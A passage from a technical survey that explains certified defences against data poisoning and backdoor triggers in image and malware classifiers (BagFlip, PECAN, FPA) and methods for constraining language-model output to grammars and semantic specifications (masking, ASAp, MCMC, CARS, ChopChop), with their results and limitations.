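Zhang and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and can certify. On MNIST, with one changed pixel per poisoned image and no trigger in the test input, plain bagging scored 66.8 percent at 0.5 percent poisoning and zero at 1 percent. BagFlip, with noise that gave each pixel a 20 percent chance of changing, scored 73.9 and 46.2 percent at the same poisoning levels. The noise lowered accuracy on clean data from 94.5 to 90.7 percent. When the attacker could change whole images, however, plain bagging did better than BagFlip on MNIST.

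These certificates are probabilistic because BagFlip cannot train a model on every possible bag. It estimates the vote from 1,000 models, with 99.9 percent confidence. Training those models on MNIST took about 16 hours on one graphics processor, and preparing a table of certificates took another two, though the later PECAN paper reports eight hours for the table. To keep the stated confidence, the user has to retrain the models after a fixed number of predictions. Against backdoors, BagFlip could certify almost nothing on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, or on EMBER, a malware dataset, because neither tolerates enough noise.

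Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *PECAN*, replace random sampling with fixed partitions, which makes the certificate deterministic:

1. PECAN divides the training data into separate parts and trains one network on each. An added or deleted example can affect only one network.
2. For each input, an existing verifier checks whether a trigger of the permitted size could change each network's prediction. Networks that fail the check abstain.
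3. PECAN counts the remaining votes and calculates how many additions or deletions the result can withstand.

The number, called the certified radius, is

⌊(N₁ − N₂ − N₃ − t) / 2⌋

where N₁ is the number of certified votes for the winning label, N₂ the number for the runner-up and N₃ the number of abstentions. The brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. Suppose seven of nine networks vote "malware", one votes "safe" and one abstains. The radius is 2. In the worst case the abstaining network joins the "safe" side and the attacker turns two "malware" votes, but "malware" still wins by five to four. A third changed vote would reverse the result. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion and an addition, so this radius covers two added examples or one altered example.

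PECAN can reuse its networks for any number of predictions and computes a certificate in seconds. But more partitions leave each network with less training data. In the malware experiment, 600,000 training programs were divided among 3,000 networks, so each trained on only 200.

That experiment poisoned 0.1 percent of the training data and changed up to three features in each affected program. An attack succeeds when the detector recognises a piece of malware but classifies it as safe once the trigger is added.

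| Defence | Attack success (%) | Abstentions on malware with trigger (%) | Accuracy on clean test set (%) | Abstentions on clean test set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | none | 98.4 | none |
| Isolation Forest (no certificate) | 28.7 | none | 94.2 | none |
| PECAN | 2.2 | 68.4 | 42.4 | 56.4 |
| PECAN, forced to answer | 25.5 | none | 89.2 | none |
| FPA (certified) | 0.7 | 65.0 | 76.4 | 23.4 |

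PECAN stops nearly all the attacks, mostly by declining to answer. It also abstains on more than half of ordinary programs, so another system or a person has to handle those. Zhang and colleagues recommend such a fallback, and warn that attackers might cause abstentions to make the detector useless. When PECAN has to answer every time, its advantage over Isolation Forest, which filters out unusual training examples, shrinks to about three points.

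FPA, a competing method by Hammoudeh and Lowd that gives each classifier a different portion of the features, beats PECAN on every measure in this test. But FPA does much worse on images with larger triggers, where it abstained every time. On a two-class subset of CIFAR10, PECAN reduced attack success from 95.5 to 0.9 percent, though it abstained on 77 percent of the images with triggers. FPA also cannot handle changed labels or added and deleted examples.

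To justify these drawbacks, the PECAN paper argues that defences without proofs tend to fail against attacks their designers did not anticipate. The malware results give this some support, since attacks on five such defences still succeeded at rates between 29 and 67 percent. But the certified radii on CIFAR10 and EMBER are small, and the paper suggests combining PECAN with uncertified defences, because the certificate covers small amounts of poison and larger amounts are easier to detect.

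### Poisoning certificates in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made the certificates more general but still mostly uses the same small datasets. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, treat the number of poisoned examples separately from the size of the change to each one, and allow many kinds of noise. Their framework reproduces BagFlip's certificates exactly and computes them faster when the attacker can change only a few features. On MNIST images of 1 and 7, it certifies over 45 percent of test images against backdoors when 2 percent of the training set is poisoned. An earlier method that adds noise but does not use bags certifies almost none when more than 0.5 percent is poisoned.

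That result applies when each poisoned image is within a numerical distance of 1 from the original, equivalent to switching one pixel fully from black to white. In a related test without triggers, Rose and Oprea found that once the allowed distance reaches 2, or four fully switched pixels, their certificates are little better than those from plain bagging.

Other researchers have returned to certifying the training algorithm. According to Rose and Oprea, Sosnin and colleagues extended abstract interpretation to gradient-based training in 2025, a next step that Drews and colleagues had suggested after decision trees. *FullCert* (2024) also pursues deterministic certificates that cover both the training and the use of a neural network. For networks that process graphs, *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) presents a defence against arbitrary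 changes to nodes, their features and the connections between them. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) addresses attackers who adapt while a model is still learning from new data.

Cost remains a major obstacle for methods based on random samples. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR10, and list the need for thousands of models as a limitation. Training a digit classifier a thousand times is affordable, but training a large language model even once is a major expense.

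## What can be guaranteed about the output of language models

In a 2024 project slide, D'Antoni and colleagues propose using constrained decoding to guarantee that code from a language model meets a user's specification. At each step of generation, constrained decoding blocks any token that would make the specification impossible to meet, and so, they write, it "can force LLM output to satisfy specification".

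Certifying robustness over a whole set of inputs requires analyzing the network, which for transformers has worked only at small sizes. Constrained decoding guarantees a property of each output string, regardless of the prompt or what the network computes. It works on both small and large models, and D'Antoni's group has tested its methods on models with up to 70 billion parameters. But it cannot guarantee properties that involve more than one output, such as giving the same answer to two wordings of a question.

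### Blocking tokens one at a time

A constrained decoder adds a check to the usual way of generating text:

1. The model reads the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
2. A checker works out which tokens leave at least one legal way to finish.
3. The decoder sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, which is called masking, and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1.
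4. It draws a token, appends it and starts again. The model may end the text only when the text is complete and legal.

The specification is usually a context-free grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are well formed. Programming languages and data formats have such grammars. In arithmetic, for example, a digit or another opening bracket may follow "(3 +", but a closing bracket may not. If the decoder allows only legal continuations, every finished text is legal, but the model may never finish. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, mention decoders that keep opening brackets and never produce a complete string.

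The check in step 2 is slow because a model's tokens do not line up with the units of a grammar. One token may hold half a variable name, and another may hold a bracket plus the start of the next word. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) report in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* that earlier tools needed either more than a second per token or more than half an hour of preparation per grammar. Their tool, GreatGramma, works out in advance which sequences of grammar units each token could produce, and ignores sequences that no token can produce. It prepares a grammar 17.71 times as fast on average and then needs 5 to 32 milliseconds per token. The faster preparation helps most when every task has its own grammar. The team also found that some existing tools blocked legal tokens, which lets no illegal text through but can prevent the model from producing the right answer.

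### How masking distorts the model's choices

Masking also changes how likely the legal strings are. Suppose a model writes two-letter strings and the specification forbids only "ab". The first letter is "a" 90 percent of the time and "b" 10 percent. After "a", the next letter is "a" 10 percent of the time and "b" 90 percent. After "b", both letters are equally likely.

| String | Model's own probability | Share among legal strings | Share under masking |
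|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.09 | 47% | 90% |
| ab | 0.81 | forbidden | forbidden |
| ba | 0.05 | 26% | 5% |
| bb | 0.05 | 26% | 5% |

The third column restricts the model's own distribution to the legal strings by dividing each of their probabilities by the total, 0.19. Masking instead allows a as the first letter because "aa" is legal, picks it 90 percent of the time, and must then pick a again. It therefore produces "aa" 18 times as often as "ba", although "aa" is less than twice as likely under the model's own distribution.

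Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) identified this distortion in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* and gave a similar example with a real prompt. When the model Mixtral is asked for a binary string ending in 1, it complies about 90 percent of the time. The team then imposed a grammar that allows only 00000 and the five-digit strings starting with 1. Under masking, only 30 percent of the strings ended in 1, because any string that began with 0 had to become 00000.

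The remedy is to weight each token by the chance that the model, without any constraint, would go on to complete a legal string:

Q(token | text) ∝ P(token | text) × c(text + token)

Here P is the model's probability, c is the chance of a legal completion, and ∝ means that the results must be scaled to add up to 1. In the example, c is 0.1 after a and 1 after b. The weights for the first letter are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for a and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for b, so the decoder picks a 47 percent of the time, which is the correct rate. Masking amounts to using c = 1 whenever a legal completion exists, however improbable.

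Calculating c exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all continuations, which is infeasible for real text. The paper's algorithm, ASAp, starts with c = 1, as masking does, and corrects the estimate after each sample. It goes back through the string it just produced, counts the blocked tokens at each position as zero, and recomputes c for every earlier position. If the first sample in the example is "aa", 90 percent of the probability after a turns out to lead to an illegal string, so ASAp lowers c from 1 to 0.1, and all later samples have the right distribution. A real vocabulary creates far more branches, and the estimate stays at 1 on those that no sample has reached. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates never fall below the true values and eventually converge to them, but their proof gives no useful limit on how long this takes.

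In practice it can take a very long time. The team drew 2,000 samples from Mistral-7B for each of 36 tasks. On the 30 programming tasks, ASAp came closer to the right distribution overall than masking, but its effect on correctness was mixed. ASAp produced correct loop invariants (conditions that stay true throughout a loop) 38 percent more often than masking, and correct string-handling programs 73 percent less often. On one string task, ASAp produced 1,588 correct samples and masking produced 12. On another, which turns a full name into initials such as "N.F.", masking produced 363 and ASAp 69.

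The paper names slow convergence as the main limitation of ASAp. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that the number of illegal strings to discover can grow exponentially with the length of the text. ASAp may then do little better than letting the model write freely and throwing away any illegal output.

### Faster corrections

Throwing away illegal drafts is called rejection sampling. It gives exactly the right distribution, but it discards 81 percent of the drafts in the two-letter example, and with real specifications it can discard almost all of them. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B for test files for the database program SQLite, and only 2 of 500 drafts satisfied their grammar.

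Their own method uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a standard way to sample from a distribution by repeated small corrections. It starts with a masked sample. In each round it keeps the beginning of the current string, generates a new ending with masking, and accepts the new string with probability

min { 1, [P(new) × q(old | new)] / [P(old) × q(new | old)] }

where q is the probability of proposing one string from the other. In the two-letter example, suppose that each proposal starts from scratch. For a move from "aa" to "ba" the ratio is (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.09 × 0.05) = 10, so the method always accepts. It accepts the reverse move one time in ten. The share of "aa" starts at masking's 90 percent and falls to about 53 percent after ten rounds, fairly close to the correct 47. Every intermediate string is legal, so the user can stop at any time.

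Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues also used ten rounds. They tested whether the better distribution helped with fuzzing, which looks for bugs by running a program on thousands of altered inputs. Starting from 100 generated SQLite files, the fuzzer reached 33.7 percent of the program's branches in an hour with the best MCMC variant, 29.9 percent with ASAp and 28.3 percent with masking. But the MCMC variants closest to the model's distribution reached slightly fewer branches than the others, so matching the model is only a rough guide to usefulness. The experiment covered just one model and two programs.

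CARS, the method of Parys and colleagues, makes rejection sampling less wasteful by ruling out tokens it has already found to be illegal. The model writes each draft without masking. At each position, CARS records every token that the grammar forbids there and removes its probability from future drafts. It returns the draft if it is legal and discards it if not. In the two-letter example, once CARS has discarded "ab", the model can't generate it again. ASAp keeps similar records, but it returns masked samples, so the early ones are biased. With CARS, even the first string returned has exactly the right distribution.

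Parys and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B translate 1,034 questions into database queries and counted how many queries returned the right result.

| Method | Right result (%) | Drafts per query |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 52.5 | 1.00 |
| MCMC, ten rounds | 56.9 | 10.00 |
| Plain rejection sampling | 57.6 | 2.06 |
| CARS | 57.8 | 1.11 |

Avoiding the distortion raises accuracy by about five points. Plain rejection sampling matches CARS within the margin of error, since this model writes a legal query about half the time anyway. CARS helps more when legal drafts are rare. For XML files, it needed 440 drafts to produce 100 valid ones, while plain rejection sampling did not produce 100 in 2,000 drafts.

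CARS has trouble when each failed draft rules out very little. If the specification requires a certain token in position 20, a failed draft rules out only continuations of its own first 19 tokens. In one SQLite experiment, neither CARS nor any other exact method got 100 valid files from the Qwen models in 2,000 attempts. Parys and colleagues recommend approximate methods for such cases.

Other groups have tried to avoid repeated drafts. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, train a small model to predict c from 1,000 sample texts per grammar. Their decoder, SHIM, takes at most 1.25 times as long as masking. In their tests, MCMC took 2.4 to 20 times as long as SHIM per valid sample, and CARS took 3.4 to 4.2 times as long to return its first valid sample. SHIM's output is always legal, but its weights are learned estimates, so unlike CARS it doesn't guarantee the exact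 distribution. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the language model itself to work under a grammar. On two tasks, a single pass scored higher than sampling methods that generate ten candidates.

### Constraints on what a program means

A grammar can require a program to be well formed, but it cannot express many properties that depend on meaning, such as whether a program adds a number to a truth value. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lets users write constraints on a program's structure instead of its text.

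In ChopChop's introductory example, the model must write a sum of odd numbers with an even total. Suppose it has written "1+2". ChopChop describes every program that could begin this way, including those where the last number continues, as in "1+221". There are infinitely many, but their structure repeats, so a finite description that refers back to itself can represent them all. User-written functions called pruners then remove the programs that break a rule. One pruner removes programs containing even numbers, and another removes those with odd totals. Since "1+221" survives, "1+2" is acceptable. If the model adds another plus sign, the 2 is final and no program survives, so ChopChop blocks the plus sign.

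Nagy and colleagues call a checker sound if every partial text it accepts has a legal completion, and complete if it accepts every partial text that has one. The decoder is sound if every program it returns meets the specification. ChopChop tests the finished program once more before returning it, so the decoder stays sound even with an unsound checker, which only lets the model run into dead ends. An incomplete checker, however, can block good programs.

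With a complete checker and common sampling methods, every valid program is at least as likely with constraints as without them. This theorem doesn't rule out the distortion described earlier. The two-letter example satisfies it, even though masking leaves "ba" at 5 percent while raising "aa" from 9 to 90 percent.

The team tested two kinds of specification. In the first, the model had to rewrite a short arithmetic program as an equivalent one. ChopChop accepts only programs it can derive from the original by a list of rules, such as x + y = y + x, within a fixed computational limit, because no algorithm can decide equivalence for all programs. In the second, the model had to write TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checking. The pruner keeps all correctly typed programs and some with type errors, so it is complete but unsound. No pruner can remove exactly the programs with type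 errors, because the set of correctly typed programs lacks the repeating structure that ChopChop needs.

The table adds up the successes of three models with 6.7 to 13 billion parameters, each run at five levels of randomness.

| Task | Runs | No constraint | Grammar only | ChopChop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent program, plain prompt | 150 | 0 | 0 | 118 |
| Equivalent program, prompt asks for marked-off code | 150 | 26 | 39 | 124 |
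| TypeScript that compiles | 1,080 | 781 | 651 | 932 |

The zeros are partly due to formatting, since the models often added explanations to their code. The grammar did not always prevent this. One model wrote an English sentence that the grammar accepted as a series of function calls. ChopChop would reject it because it is not equivalent to the original program.

ChopChop's failures are runs that produced no acceptable program within 150 seconds. In one example, a model constrained only by the grammar declared a variable as constant and later changed it. ChopChop would block the change but keep the declaration, and a model in that position often fills the remaining space with comments or blanks. A specialised TypeScript checker by Mündler and colleagues succeeded in 1,035 of the 1,080 runs, mainly because it covers more of the language than ChopChop does.

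The checks added between 49 and 564 milliseconds per token. Nagy and colleagues call this overhead very small, but for TypeScript on the largest model, the checks added 107 to 173 milliseconds to the usual 81, more than doubling the time per token.

Properties that depend on particular values are harder still. Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026) argue in *AGDECODE* that ChopChop's descriptions become unmanageably large when they must distinguish the possible values of a variable. Their system translates the unfinished program into logical constraints and passes them to a solver. In C, for example, it allows a division by num only if the preceding code rules out num = 0. When the solver cannot decide, the system can either reject the token, which may lose a good program, or carry on and settle the question later.

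### Legal output can still be wrong

In the TypeScript experiment, a program counted as correct if it compiled. One task was to write a function that returns the next perfect square after a given number, and a function that always returns 1 would have passed. CARS likewise guaranteed that every database query was grammatical, but 42 percent of the queries returned the wrong result.

A stricter specification would catch some of these errors, but many requests have no formal specification. Nobody can write down the set of all helpful explanations or fair summaries, so researchers sometimes use a measurable substitute. For example, some of the methods compared in *GrammarRL* score whether names in the output also occur in the source text. But a summary that confused the buyer with the seller would still contain all the right names.

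Masking also requires access to the model during generation to block tokens. The corrections need the token probabilities as well. The 2024 slide described planned tools that would work with any language model "through known APIs", the interfaces that companies offer to programmers. If an interface returns only finished text, the user can still reject illegal answers and ask again, but can't steer the model away from them. The group ran its main experiments on models with public weights.

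Diffusion language models fill in several positions at once instead of writing from left to right, so choosing each position separately can produce an invalid combination. Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, give the example of two-character numbers. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so a full stop is possible in either position, but separate choices can produce "..". Their method chooses all positions jointly. On a test of function calls, it raised Dream-7B's accuracy from 63.9 to 71.5 percent. It handles only specifications that a finite automaton can check, so it cannot ensure that brackets match when there is no limit on how deeply they are nested.

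### Checking the specification

If software can enforce almost any specification, the main difficulty is making sure the specification is right. A proof cannot show that it is, just as it could not show whether a bias model matched the real bias in a dataset. The problem can be worse for generated code, because a language model may write both the program and the specification and make the same mistake in each. A user who cannot read the formal language is unlikely to notice the mistake.

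ChopChop's rewriting task partly avoids the problem by using an existing program as the specification. But any bug in that program carries over to the new one, and the rewriting rules also need checking. Nagy and colleagues reviewed 600 outputs from the runs without ChopChop's equivalence check and found 8 that could count as equivalent although the rules failed to prove it.

Partial specifications leave less to check. Almost every programmer wants code without type errors or division by zero, whatever the code is for. Nagy and colleagues expect users to write constraints for a whole area of application instead of for each task, so that one careful review can serve thousands of programs. AGDECODE's rules for C, which also cover null pointers and uninitialized variables, are of this kind. They catch dangerous errors without anyone having to define what the program should do, so even an empty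 function satisfies them all. Tests or human review still have to establish that the program does the right thing.

Even a partial specification can do harm if it is wrong. The TypeScript grammar covered only part of the language, and imposing it reduced the number of programs that compiled from 781 to 651. Models that would otherwise have written "new Array", which the grammar did not allow, wrote "newArray", a call to a function that does not exist. The damage was visible in that experiment because there were also runs without constraints. In ordinary use, a specification that is too strict is harder to notice than one that is too loose, because the user never sees the programs it blocked.
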